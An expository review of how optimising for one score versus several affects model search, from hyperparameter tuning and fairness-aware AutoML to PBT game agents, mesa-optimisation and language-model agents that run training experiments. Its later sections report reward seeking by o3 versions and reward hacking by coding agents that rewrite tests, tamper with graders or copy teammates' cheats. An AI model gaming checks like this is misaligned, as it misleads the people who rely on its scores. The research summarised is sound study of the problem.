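Hypervolume favours searches that return a broad range of good trade-offs, as MO-PBT was built to do. Suppose one search returns a single model that scores 0.8 on both aims, while another returns three models that score (1, 0.3), (0.7, 0.7) and (0.3, 1). Measured from (0, 0), the first search has a hypervolume of 0.64 and the second 0.67. The second scores higher, although the first is better for anyone who wants a balanced model.

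The totals also depend on the reference point. For each aim, Dushatskiy and colleagues set it 10 per cent of the range beyond the worst value on any method's front. If one method finds very inaccurate but perfectly fair models, the point moves outwards and extreme models count for more in every method's total. Dushatskiy and colleagues acknowledged this dependence and therefore also reported coverage, where the results were more mixed. On the two-aim fairness tasks, MO-ASHA had slightly higher average coverage than MO-PBT, though most of its models were of lower quality. On CelebA, random search had the highest coverage.

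A search with a high hypervolume therefore gives people a good set of models to choose from, but the one they pick may be no better than the model they would have got by optimizing a single well-chosen number.

### When the winner is worse on new data

Selecting a model on one measure can also fail to find the best model by that measure on new data, because the winner's validation score is partly luck. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) studied how often continuing a search makes the chosen model worse on new data.

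Schneider and colleagues define overtuning as the test error of the current winner minus the lowest test error of any winner so far. Suppose the bank's first forest has a test error of 25 per cent, a later winner has 22 per cent, and the final winner has 23 per cent despite its better validation score. The overtuning is 1 percentage point. Relative overtuning divides this by the largest reduction in test error that any winner achieved over the first forest, here 3 points, which gives one-third. If the final winner had a test error of 26 per cent, the relative figure would be 4/3, and the bank would have done better to keep its first forest. They call any relative figure above 1 severe.

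A reanalysis of seven published collections of tuning runs found no overtuning in about 60 per cent of runs, relative overtuning below 0.1 in 70 per cent, and severe overtuning in 10 per cent. These shares exclude the 38.5 per cent of runs in which tuning improved the test score by less than 0.001, because relative overtuning is a ratio that would be unstable for them. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half the runs had some and over 15 per cent had severe overtuning.

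In an analysis of 14,400 random searches, using 5,000 rows of data instead of 500 cut the odds of overtuning nearly in half. Repeated cross-validation, which uses each part of the data in turn as the validation set, cut them by almost 40 per cent compared with a single validation set. Longer searches raised the odds, but the effect levelled off. Bayesian optimisation made overtuning slightly more common than random search did, but the resulting loss was smaller. A team tuning a flexible model on the 1,000 rows of German Credit data with one validation set would run a fairly high risk of overtuning.

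Adding aims doesn't cure overtuning, which is a different problem from neglect. A second measure may be even noisier than the first. In the COMPAS results from 2020, the fairness-aware search chose models with an average fairness ratio of 97.0 per cent on validation data but 41.6 per cent on test data. Cruz and colleagues attribute the gap to the small dataset and a strict limit of 2 per cent on false positives. With so few errors allowed, the ratio between two racial groups can depend on a few people. The test result was still better than ordinary Hyperband's 24.1 per cent, but a team that trusted the validation figure would have believed it had almost eliminated the disparity.

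The same luck can affect every point on a Pareto front. When Dushatskiy and colleagues rescored their selected models on test data, MO-PBT still led, but by less on some tasks. On Adult with two aims, its hypervolume was 3.79, against 3.75 for MO-ASHA.

### Whether a different method comes out best

Researchers use tuning to compare training methods as well as to build models, and tuning for a single objective can distort what a whole field believes about those methods. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) examined methods for training image classifiers whose answers can be certified. To certify an answer, software tries to prove that no change to the image's pixels below a set size can alter it. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the answer is correct and this proof succeeds. Natural accuracy is the share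 of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Raising one usually lowers the other.

Earlier papers typically reported one configuration of each method. Some researchers had tuned for certified accuracy alone, others for the sum of the two accuracies, and most did not say. Kaulen and colleagues instead searched for a front for each of four methods, the older IBP and CROWN-IBP and the newer SABR and MTL-IBP. They ran 300 trials per method on each benchmark. The fractions in the table are the largest change allowed to each pixel, where 1 is the full range of brightness.

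| Benchmark | Best where natural accuracy is high | Best where certified accuracy is high |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, changes up to 2/255 | SABR | MTL-IBP, narrowly |
| CIFAR-10, changes up to 8/255 | IBP and CROWN-IBP | SABR and MTL-IBP |
| Tiny ImageNet, changes up to 1/255 | SABR | MTL-IBP |

No method is best at every point of the trade-off, so almost any of them can win a comparison made at just one point. At the larger pixel changes, the four methods performed similarly, and recent progress looked smaller than the original papers had suggested.

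Not all of the improvement comes from having two aims. Kaulen and colleagues also searched a wider range of settings than earlier teams and found that many published configurations were poorly tuned. On CIFAR-10 with small changes to the images, CROWN-IBP gained nearly 6 per cent in natural accuracy over the best earlier result. A careful single-objective search might have found part of that gain.

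For their main results, Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test set to match common practice, although they call the practice "clearly problematic". When they tuned on a separate validation set for CIFAR-10, every front was worse. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. However, the validation images came from the training set, which may have left less data for training and caused some of the drop.

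A second aim can also change which type of model a tool selects. Simões and Correia (2026), in *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML*, used an evolutionary AutoML system that chooses the rows and columns of data as well as the model. One version scored candidates on predictive performance alone. The other gave performance a weight of 0.8 and the average of three fairness measures a weight of 0.2. Each version had 30 minutes per search and produced 150 solutions on each of three datasets. The performance-only version mostly chose complex ensembles, which combine many models. The version that included fairness chose a more varied set of models, with a shift towards simpler ones such as logistic regression, and used 35.7 per cent less data.

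Simões and Correia report an average fairness gain of 14.5 per cent for a 9.4 per cent loss of predictive performance. A plain average of the changes they list for each measure and dataset is less favourable, with a fairness gain of about 10.5 per cent and a performance loss of about 11.5 per cent. The results differed sharply between datasets. On credit-card data, the gap between groups in positive predictions fell from 0.49 to 0.34, but the share of positive cases that were found also fell, from 37 to 26 per cent. On Adult, fairness hardly changed, and one of the three measures got worse.

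Their record of how the searches progressed is more informative about neglect. In the performance-only version, performance improved from one generation to the next while the fairness measures stayed almost unchanged. Neglecting fairness did not reduce it here, whereas fairness declined in the ordinary searches that Cruz and colleagues describe. The two studies used different fairness measures and tools, so it isn't clear which pattern is more typical.

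### From benchmarks to developers

In all these experiments, the researchers decided in advance that fairness or robustness mattered, obtained the labels needed to measure it, and included it in the score. Once it is in the score, the software usually improves it, often with a modest loss on other measures. A developer in ordinary work has to decide unprompted that such a property matters, and a benchmark can't measure how often developers do so.

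The single-objective baselines also leave out the developer's judgement by counting the highest-scoring model as the one a team would release. But many of the practitioners interviewed about AutoML looked at more than the metric. If a team would have rejected an unfair top-scoring model anyway, the benchmark overstates the benefit of including fairness in the score, but it is about right if the team would have accepted that model because the tool's leaderboard listed it first.

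The history of certified training suggests that researchers can make narrow comparisons even when no tool pushes them to. According to Kaulen and colleagues, most researchers in that field had tuned by hand, looking for one configuration that compared well with earlier papers. Their readers expected a new method to beat the previous best. That expectation may be a stronger pressure than anything in a tuning library, though it falls on academics and may not apply to a bank.

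The experiments also don't show what people do with a Pareto front once they have one. Dushatskiy and colleagues scored whole sets of models without choosing among them, while Cruz and colleagues used a formula to choose. Most of Cruz's team worked at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company where business requirements determine the performance metric and clients often also demand a particular type of model. A Feedzai client would have to decide whether fairer refusals are worth missing another 44 frauds in every 1,000, and Cruz and colleagues do not report asking any client to make that choice.

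## Whether selection on one number produces single-minded systems

The tuning experiments show that a search on one score can leave a model worse on other measures. The claim that such a search produces single-minded systems goes further. The most useful evidence on it comes from agents (systems that choose a series of actions), especially a population of game-playing agents that DeepMind selected purely for winning.

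### How repeated selection could remove other aims

The argument that selection on one number produces single-minded systems is an analogy with natural selection. In population-based training (PBT), models with a behaviour that lowers the score lose more comparisons and leave fewer copies. Over many rounds, behaviour that serves another aim should survive only if it also raises the score or has no effect on it.

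Even a small cost is enough. Suppose half of a large population of English-to-German translation models use polite forms of address, and that this makes them lose 55 per cent of their comparisons with the other half. In each round, every model meets a random rival and copies it if the rival wins. If p is the share of polite models, their average share after the next round is

p − 0.55p(1 − p) + 0.45p(1 − p) = p − 0.1p(1 − p).

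The share falls from 50 per cent to below 1 per cent within 50 rounds, and DeepMind's translation experiment had about 200 rounds. If politeness did not affect the score, its share would drift up or down by chance.

In the real experiment, a model copied a rival only when a statistical test showed that the rival was better, so many small differences would have had no effect. Training can also restore what selection removes. These models learn from human translations, and if those translations use polite forms, the training loss pushes every model back towards them between rounds of copying. The selection metric is only one of several influences on the model, which may also learn aims from the data that nobody included in a score.

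Selection on a single score can also favor systems that balance several aims. For example, repeated selection on BlackRock's penalty formula would keep every aim in the formula within its limit.

Selection is also weak compared with training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) measures the strength of a search by how many times it halves the set of possibilities. Picking the best of 100 models halves the set fewer than seven times, and Zoph and Le's search over 12,800 architectures halved it fewer than 14 times. Training adjusted the weights of each translation model 400,000 times. The comparison is rough, since one well-placed halving can matter more than thousands of small adjustments. In particular, a search has much more influence if it chooses what the training rewards.

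### Classifiers and agents

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is "optimized to do" from what it "optimizes for". In their example, a designer searched for a bottle cap shape that keeps water in the bottle, but the cap itself does not search for anything. They call a system an "optimiser" only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that do well on some objective represented inside it. They say image classifiers are not generally optimisers.

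Selecting the bank's random forest for accuracy doesn't give it the aim of being accurate. The forest does not compare possible answers by their effect on its accuracy, and it would not try to attract applicants whose outcomes are easier to predict to improve its record.

A classifier can still behave single-mindedly without pursuing anything. When Dushatskiy and colleagues selected for fairness alone, they got classifiers that gave everyone the same answer. The bank could replace such a model with one from a search on a better score. An agent that really pursued a single goal would be harder to deal with, because it might find ways of achieving it that never came up in training.

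### Agents selected for winning

Capture the flag is a team version of the video game Quake III Arena. Each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base, and players can tag opponents to send them back to their starting point. The team that has captured more flags after five minutes wins. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes 30 agents trained together in games of two against two, on maps that changed from game to game.

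The training had two levels.

1. At the inner level, reinforcement learning adjusted each agent's weights to maximise the expected total of w(ρ₀) + γw(ρ₁) + γ²w(ρ₂) + …, where ρ stands for the points event at each step of the game, w converts it into a reward, and γ is 0.99.
2. At the outer level, PBT adjusted w and the hyperparameters to maximise the probability that the agent's team won.

The agents acted 15 times a second, so a reward seven seconds away counted about a third as much as an immediate one. The inner level therefore optimized mostly over the next few seconds, while the outer level optimized over the whole match.

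The reward function w covered 13 events, including picking up a flag, tagging an opponent and a capture by the other team. The researchers decided which events were good and which were bad, and each agent started with rewards of random size. From time to time the software compared an agent with another from the population. If the first agent's estimated chance of winning was too low, it copied the other's network, rewards and hyperparameters. Each copied reward then had a 5 per cent chance of rising or falling by 20 per cent. The rewards could change in size but not in sign, so PBT adjusted only how much each event on the human-chosen list mattered.

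An agent played at least 1,000 games between such changes. Over 450,000 games, it could therefore copy another agent at most about 450 times, while reinforcement learning updated its weights roughly 625,000 times. But those few hundred rounds of selection shaped the rewards that all the updates trained the agent to earn.

The researchers also trained simpler versions to see which parts mattered. When the match result was the only reward, the agent learned nothing, because a single result gives too little information about thousands of actions. The table gives the other versions' scores in a test without opponents, which measures how well two copies of an agent explore a new map and work together. The game's own scripted players averaged 14 flags in this test.

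| Training | Source of the rewards | Flags per match |
|---|---|---|
| One agent playing against itself | Quake's standard points | 9 |
| Population of agents | Quake's standard points | 14 |
| Population of agents | Evolved by PBT | 23 |
| Population of agents whose networks work at two speeds | Evolved by PBT | 37 |

Evolving the rewards alone raised the total from 14 to 23 flags. The standard scoring gives a player six points for capturing a flag and none when the other team captures one. The evolved rewards included a penalty for the other team's captures. This penalty doubled during training, and the agents spent more time defending their base towards the end. The reward for picking up a flag started large and later shrank.

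The full agents easily beat people. A team of two humans captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than a team of two agents, and a human paired with an agent had a 5 per cent chance of beating two agents. After 12 hours of practice, two professional game testers won 25 per cent of their games on changing maps, but they learned to win consistently on one fixed map by studying the routes the agents usually took.

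Fast reactions explain only part of this. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki et al., 2019) reports a further test in which the agents received the picture about a quarter of a second late, similar to a human player's reaction time. Strong human players still won only 21 per cent of the time. Tournament participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players.

These results count against a simple version of the worry, that selection on one number produces agents that do only one thing. Selection favoured rewards for attack, defence and help from a teammate, and the agents cooperated well with partners they had never met. Training only on the single result produced no useful behaviour.

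But the various rewards survived because they helped agents win. The agents' habit of following a teammate became common midway through training, then mostly disappeared as they learned to divide the work in more complementary ways. Reinforcement learning may have removed the habit rather than PBT, but either way it lasted only while it was useful, even though a human partner might have liked it.

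As with Go, people also want little from a player of this game besides winning, so the experiment couldn't show whether concern for some aim outside the game would have survived selection. A better test would use a version in which some winning tactics spoiled the game for human teammates, keep winning as the selection metric, and measure how often the agents used those tactics.

### Whether one number can express every goal

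In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that maximising reward could account for intelligence and all its abilities. They meant a scalar reward, a single number at each step. One of their examples is an agent that receives a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect many pebbles, it may need to recognise them, find beaches, understand tides and persuade people to help.

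In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied that this example resembles a well-known thought experiment about a machine that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. The pebble collector would have many abilities, but it would use them all to collect pebbles. Silver and colleagues had also said that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues answered that linear weights cannot capture some trade-offs, and that some goals, such as a strict order of priorities, cannot be expressed as a scalar.

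They also point out that natural selection has one criterion, reproductive success, yet it produced animals with separate drives for food, water, social contact and sex. The relative importance of these drives changes with circumstances, since food matters more to a hungry animal. They concede that an artificial agent with a scalar reward might develop several internal rewards in a similar way, but they think it more practical for people to design those rewards. The Quake agents combine the two approaches, because people listed the events and selection set the rewards for those events.

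Keeping the rewards separate also lets an agent learn about each objective, so it can adapt quickly if priorities change. An agent that received only a total lacks the information to do this. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory. A system with separate rewards that had never weighed an animal's safety against damage to products could recognise that it didn't know the right trade-off, and ask a person or shut down safely.

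*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) treats a goal as a ranking of possible histories, including gambles between them. It proves that a scalar reward can represent this ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms.

- Completeness: for any two options, the goal ranks one above the other or treats them as equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
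- Independence: mixing both options with the same chance of a third does not change their order.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on that step.

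If all five axioms hold, the value of a history that starts with step t and continues with h is u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where r(t) is the reward for the step. The axioms allow a goal to combine several aims. Bowling and colleagues mention an autonomous taxi that must balance safety, timeliness and energy use. A scalar reward can express that balance if the designer's trade-offs satisfy the axioms.

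A goal that includes a limit on an average can violate independence. Suppose a taxi company wants as many trips as possible while using at most 10 units of energy a day on average (the figures are invented). Plan A gives 20 trips for 10 units, and plan B gives 30 trips for 14. The company must prefer A because B exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin toss each morning decides between the chosen plan and plan C, which gives 10 trips for 4 units. Mixing A with C averages 15 trips for 7 units, and mixing B with C averages 20 trips for 9. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the company now prefers the one with B. Mixing both plans with C in the same way has reversed the company's preference, which violates independence, so no scalar reward of the kind in the theorem can represent its goal.

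*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that no reward based only on an agent's current situation and action can capture certain tasks, such as acting differently in two situations when it doesn't matter which action goes with which. Completeness is also doubtful for values such as justice and mercy, because a person may be unable to rank them yet not consider them equal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must reject goals with such incomparable parts.

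This debate matters less for a model search, because a search only has to rank a finite list of finished models. A reward has to express a goal as a sum over moments, and the theorem also covers every possible gamble. If the team's ranking is complete and transitive, the team can score each model by counting the candidates that are no better, and these scores reproduce the ranking exactly. This works even if the ranking involves limits on averages or a strict order of priorities. The serious obstacle is incompleteness, because a team that can't yet say whether model B is better than model C has no complete ranking to turn into a number.

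The theorem also doesn't establish what a trained agent will pursue. Bowling and colleagues treat the designer's goal and the agent's goal as separate cases. Even if a reward expresses the designer's goal perfectly, an agent that earned a lot of it in training could have learned to pursue something else.

### What a selected agent might pursue

Hubinger and colleagues examine this possibility. They call the criterion that selects a system the base objective. If the selected system is itself an optimiser, they call the objective it uses to choose its outputs the mesa-objective. Training and selection are based on outputs, so they can't distinguish between two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behaviour.

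Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things would earn the same score in training. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, the second agent would navigate skilfully to the wrong place. It might be single-minded in seeking red things, a goal that nobody had put into the score.

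This weakens the case that selecting on a single metric produces a system that pursues that metric. It also limits what a multi-objective search can achieve. If a team scored the maze agents on both success and speed, the agent that seeks red things could still score well on both. Mazes with doors of different colours would help more than a second metric, because they would distinguish seeking red things from seeking doors.

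Hubinger and colleagues also use evolution as an example, though they warn that the analogy is loose. Humans descend from organisms that reproduced successfully, but people care about food, company and comfort, and some choose not to have children. Vamplew and colleagues use the same history to show that one criterion can produce many drives. In both arguments, the selection criterion poorly predicts what the selected creature wants.

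The paper does not claim that every selected system becomes an optimiser. Its simple model suggests when this would be worthwhile. Let P be the total power of the training process in halvings, N the number of different situations that each need their own behaviour, and x the power of the search that the trained system performs for itself. If producing that internal search uses up f(x) of the training power, the total available in each situation is

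(P − f(x))/N + x.

More internal search is worthwhile as long as each extra unit of it uses up fewer than N units of training. A system for a narrow task can therefore manage with fixed rules, while one that faces thousands of different situations may do better by planning. By this reasoning, the worry applies much more to general-purpose agents than to loan models. The paper suggests that architecture search might add slightly to the worry if it has to learn one way of designing networks for many problems, since this would favour compact, general solutions.

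Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the machine-learning systems of the time did not produce dangerous optimisers of this kind, and that the conditions under which optimisers arise were very poorly understood. They also assumed, without proof, that a system that searches internally will have a coherent objective.

More recent evidence concerns a simpler possibility, that an agent learns to pursue the score itself. This is hard to detect because, whenever the scoring is right, an agent that pursues a high score behaves like one that tries to do the task well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a way to tell the two apart. The researchers trained language models on synthetic documents that changed the models' beliefs about what the grader, which scores their answers in training, would reward. They then set the grader's supposed preferences against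 those of users or developers and counted how often the models followed each.

They applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The models often sided with the grader on coding and alignment tasks, and generally did so more as training went on. In a separate test, they used a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to exploit flaws in its scoring. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preferences by 86 per cent on average, compared with 33 per cent for the unmodified model.

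This is the most direct evidence that optimising for a score can make a system pursue the score at other people's expense. The o3 versions were still not single-minded, because they sided with the grader often but not always. The pressure came from reinforcement learning, which adjusted the weights throughout the run, and a search that chooses among a few finished models would exert far less. But such a search could add to the problem if it ranked models by the same grader. A model that follows the grader would score as well as one that pursues the task itself when the grader is right, and higher when the grader is wrong.

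## Language-model agents that run the search

In most of the searches described so far, people listed in advance what the software could change, such as the depth of a tree or the number of filters in a layer. A language-model agent can instead read the training code and rewrite any part of it. It still needs a way to tell whether a change helped, and if it runs unattended, it usually relies on a score.

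### One file, five minutes, one metric

The best-known example is *autoresearch* by Andrej Karpathy (2026), a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla. The search is built around three files. The first contains the agent's instructions, written by a person. The second prepares the data and calculates the score, and the agent may not change it. The third contains a small language model, its optimiser and its training loop, all of which the agent can change. The agent then repeats four steps.

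1. Edit the training file.
2. Train the model for five minutes on one graphics processor.
3. Measure its validation bits per byte.
4. Keep the edit if the score improved, and otherwise go back to the previous version.

This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight. Karpathy describes the design as having one GPU, one file and one metric.

If a model gives probability p to a validation text of n bytes, its score is −log₂(p)/n, and lower is better. A score of 1 means the model's predictions could compress the text to one bit per byte, compared with eight bits uncompressed. The score does not depend on the model's vocabulary size, so the agent can compare very different designs.

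In one logged overnight run in March 2026, an agent ran 126 experiments and lowered the score by 2.8 per cent, from 0.997900 to 0.969686. At the new score, 1,000 bytes of text would compress to about 970 bits instead of 998. The agent began by applying changes that had worked in an earlier run, so it did not discover all of the improvement that night. Two other finds from the earlier run, a warm-up period for the learning rate and a particular random seed, did not help this time. A seed that helps only once was probably lucky, and a search that scores every experiment on the same validation data will keep some lucky results like this (the overtuning described earlier).

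Other improvements did carry over to a somewhat larger model. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy also ran an agent for two days, and that its 700 experiments produced 20 useful changes, which together sped up the larger model's training by 11 per cent.

### Whether the wider search finds more

Some critics told Karpathy that this was AutoML under a new name. He replied that older architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", since an agent can write arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) says that agents would add little to existing tools if they only adjusted numbers within a fixed architecture.

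Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, tested this on Karpathy's task. They extracted 14 hyperparameters from the training file and gave each method 24 hours of training time, with three repeats. TPE is the form of Bayesian optimisation used in the fraud experiment. Qwen and Opus 4.6 are the language models that ran the agents, and Opus is much more capable.

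| Method | What it could change | Best bits per byte, on average |
|---|---|---|
| TPE | 14 listed settings | 0.9768 |
| Random search | 14 listed settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent (Qwen, 27 billion parameters) | 14 listed settings | 0.9904 |
| Agent (same Qwen model) | Any training code | 0.9814 |
| Agent (Opus 4.6) | Any training code | 0.9770 |
| Evolutionary search with Opus 4.6 | 14 listed settings | 0.9739 |

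The Qwen agent did worse than random search when it could choose only from the listed settings. It did much better when it could edit the code, and with Opus 4.6 instead of Qwen, the agent nearly matched TPE. The best result came from a hybrid in which an evolutionary method ran the search and used the language model on 30 per cent of trials.

Those results date from March 2026 and cover only one objective. In October, *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and set nine objectives on the same testbed, including the fewest parameters, the least training memory and the shortest delay in producing text. TPE now came last of seven methods. The smallest adequate model it found had 26.35 million parameters, while the best agent's had 13.20 million. One way agents shrank the model was to store a single block of the network and apply it eight times, which a search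 that can only adjust 14 settings can't do.

The value of a wider search seems to depend on the objective. A conventional optimiser has plenty to tune when the goal is to lower a good design's validation loss, whereas large savings in memory or parameters require changes that nobody had listed in advance. The newer agents probably also account for some of the difference. The objectives also affected the kinds of ideas the agents found. Excluding routine tuning, Chen and colleagues count two architectural changes in Karpathy's search on loss, compared with 32 distinct findings across their own nine objectives, though they ran far more searches.

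### Aims stated in words

An agent can also consider aims that are not in the score, because its instructions are ordinary text. A version adapted for Apple computers, also called *autoresearch*, tells the agent to limit memory use and prefer simple code. Memory is a "soft constraint", so a meaningful gain can justify some increase in memory use, but not a dramatic increase. An improvement of 0.001 that adds 20 lines of awkward code is probably not worth keeping, while the same improvement from deleting code definitely is. Karpathy's own log format also has a column for memory beside the score.

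A language model has some idea of what "awkward code" means without anyone defining it, whereas most tuning tools can use a second aim only if someone supplies a number for it.

The Apple version adds training speed as a signal, with approximate thresholds. The agent should keep a change that worsens the score by less than 0.003 if it makes training over 25 per cent faster, and discard one that improves the score by less than 0.005 but slows training by more than 15 per cent. The thresholds don't cover a change that improves the score by 0.01 and slows training by 20 per cent, so the agent has to use its judgement. The instructions include speed because faster training fits more steps into the five minutes, which leads to a better score later, so speed isn't really a separate aim.

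It is unclear how faithfully agents follow such preferences. The loop measures the score in every experiment but never checks whether the agent weighed simplicity sensibly. Users may also drop the secondary aims when they describe or rebuild the method. In *how to stop your autoresearch loop from cheating*, the chip maker Cerebras says only that changes are kept if the metrics are equal or better and reverted otherwise. Tobias Lütke, who runs Shopify, asked an agent to improve both the quality and the speed of a company model, but Kahn quotes a single figure for the result, a 19 per cent performance gain after 37 experiments.

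### What a five-minute score favours

Karpathy acknowledges that, because of the time limit, the search finds the best model a particular machine can train in five minutes. That model may not be the best after a week of training.

Batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each weight update, shows why. The unmodified program that Chen and colleagues started from processed 399 million tokens in ten minutes and made 761 updates, or about 524,000 tokens per update. With batches a quarter of that size, it would make roughly 3,040 updates on the same text. Each update would be noisier, but a model early in training often benefits more from extra updates than from more precise ones.

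Qu and Lu (2026), in *Bilevel Autoresearch*, found this on a slower graphics processor than Karpathy's. Their largest improvements, of 0.039 to 0.065 bits per byte, came from cutting the batch to a half or a quarter. The ordinary loop improved the score by only 0.009 on average. Its agent tried a larger batch first, saw the score get worse, and never tried a smaller one. According to the Apple instructions, a four-layer network also typically beats an eight-layer one, because it completes more steps in the time allowed.

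These are sensible choices for a short run. A long run has time for many updates at either batch size, so the advantage of small batches may shrink or disappear, and a larger network has time to use its extra capacity. The same bias affects any search that stops trials early, but here every trial is short, and finalists get a longer one only if somebody arranges it.

Chen and colleagues retrained six of their programs from scratch for an hour each, alongside the unmodified program. Agents had found the six using ten-minute training runs, searching for programs that reached a set quality in the least time, with the least text or with the fewest updates.

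One program, found by a search to minimise training text, reached 0.9593 bits per byte in 30 minutes, while the unmodified program took nearly 48. The modified program stayed ahead until about minute 51, but finished the hour at 0.9478, against 0.9295 for the unmodified program. All six of the agents' programs finished behind the unmodified one. Chen and colleagues attribute this to learning-rate schedules suited to short training. In the 0.9478 program, the learning rate had fallen to 2 per cent of its starting level by about minute 27, so the model learned little after that.

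The ideas were more durable than the programs. An agent that could select and modify ideas from all the earlier searches, and that trained for a full hour in each experiment, found a model the same size as the original that scored 0.9112. The remedy was to search again, scoring each model at the later time, which takes much more computation per experiment.

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) treats this as a general problem with small stand-in models. Such models can be informative: one team it cites accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. But small experiments cannot establish by themselves that their results will hold at a larger scale, so somebody has to run the larger experiment, as Karpathy did for his 20 changes.

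### Several objectives for an agent

AlphaEvolve, Google's program-writing system, accepts more than one objective. Google Cloud's 2026 guide gives the example of a shop that wants to keep goods in stock without holding too much inventory. The user can subtract a multiple of the inventory from the in-stock rate, maximise the in-stock rate under a limit on inventory, or report the two as separate metrics. With separate metrics, AlphaEvolve tracks a Pareto front and keeps the best program for each metric.

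Google advises using only about as many objectives as an expert can grasp, and sets a limit of three to five for separate metrics. One reason is that the loss of ranking described earlier leaves AlphaEvolve spending most of its time on programs that do well on trivial or noisy metrics. Another is that reporting five benchmarks separately can lead the system to overfit some of them, whereas a search that saw only their sum did better on new benchmarks. Google also considers a combined score easier to reason about and debug.

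That advice is partly an argument for using a single number, though it comes from the makers of a system that does not require one. It applies best when the metrics all measure the same thing, such as five tests of coding ability, and less well when they measure aims as different as accuracy and fairness.

Chen and colleagues used constraints, and one of their tests shows how much the results depend on where people set them. The agent had to find the smallest model it could with bits per byte below a limit. The table gives the results of their simplest method, which improves one program step by step, after 30 experiments at each limit.

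| Limit on bits per byte | Parameters in the smallest model | Its bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.02 | 26.5 million | 1.0195 |
| Below 1.05 | 18.9 million | 1.0497 |
| Below 2.0 | 0.69 million | 1.9963 |

Each time, the search gave up nearly all the quality that the limit allowed. This resembles the theoretical result of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which optimisation drives an attribute outside the objective to its minimum. Some of the loss was unnecessary, because under the loosest limit a second search method found a model with only 0.46 million parameters and a much better score of 1.503. The objective did not reward further gains in quality once a model was within the limit.

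Changing the objective can also undo earlier gains if the old and new objectives conflict. Chen and colleagues took a program whose model an agent had shrunk to 14.09 million parameters and had an agent reduce its training time. The time to reach the required quality fell by 21 per cent, but the model grew to 17.56 million parameters. When they had an agent reduce computation per token instead, computation fell by a third and the model stayed the same size.

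### Raising the score without doing the work

Everything above is legitimate optimisation, even where the result isn't what people wanted. An agent that can write code can also exploit a flaw in the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. Coding agents have rewritten tests, interfered with the code that grades them, and written programs that recognise a test and return the expected answer without solving the problem.

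In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how reward hacking spreads. The 17 experiments used programming tasks in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code specially for the tests, and said they could stop and explain the problem instead. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

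When working alone, 7 per cent of agents broke the rule. In teams, 33 per cent broke it in the first round, before any agent had seen a teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence given to the team agents, saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When single agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 broke the rule, compared with 4 of 68 team agents when it was left out.

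Of the agents that could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the shared record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission and that they learn a working method from the shared record.

The results matter for automated search because its loop also keeps a record of accepted work. In *autoresearch*, every kept change becomes the starting point for the next experiment. If an agent found a way to lower the measured score without improving the model, the loop would keep that change and later experiments would build on it. Vaid mentions a similar case from a 2026 study by Paglieri and colleagues, in which agents in an autonomous research swarm reported a cheat to the others but had no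 way to stop it from spreading.

Not all agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Model rankings may not be stable, however. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied such exploits far more often than an OpenAI model did. Warnings worked well when they came before the system accepted a cheat. In one experiment with a single cheater and no accepted label, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning. Vaid therefore recommends running hidden tests before a system labels anything as accepted.

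The experiments show that exposure causes copying under these conditions. They do not measure the rate in ordinary use, because every problem contained a faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Cheating also did not consistently carry over to new work. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, against 32 per cent of the others. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread widely on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

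### How much one run can establish

Much of what people know about agents running searches comes from reports of single runs. A logged run is good evidence that something is possible. For example, Karpathy's log shows that an agent can run 126 experiments and end with a better score, and one well-documented exploit is enough to show that a scoring method can be exploited.

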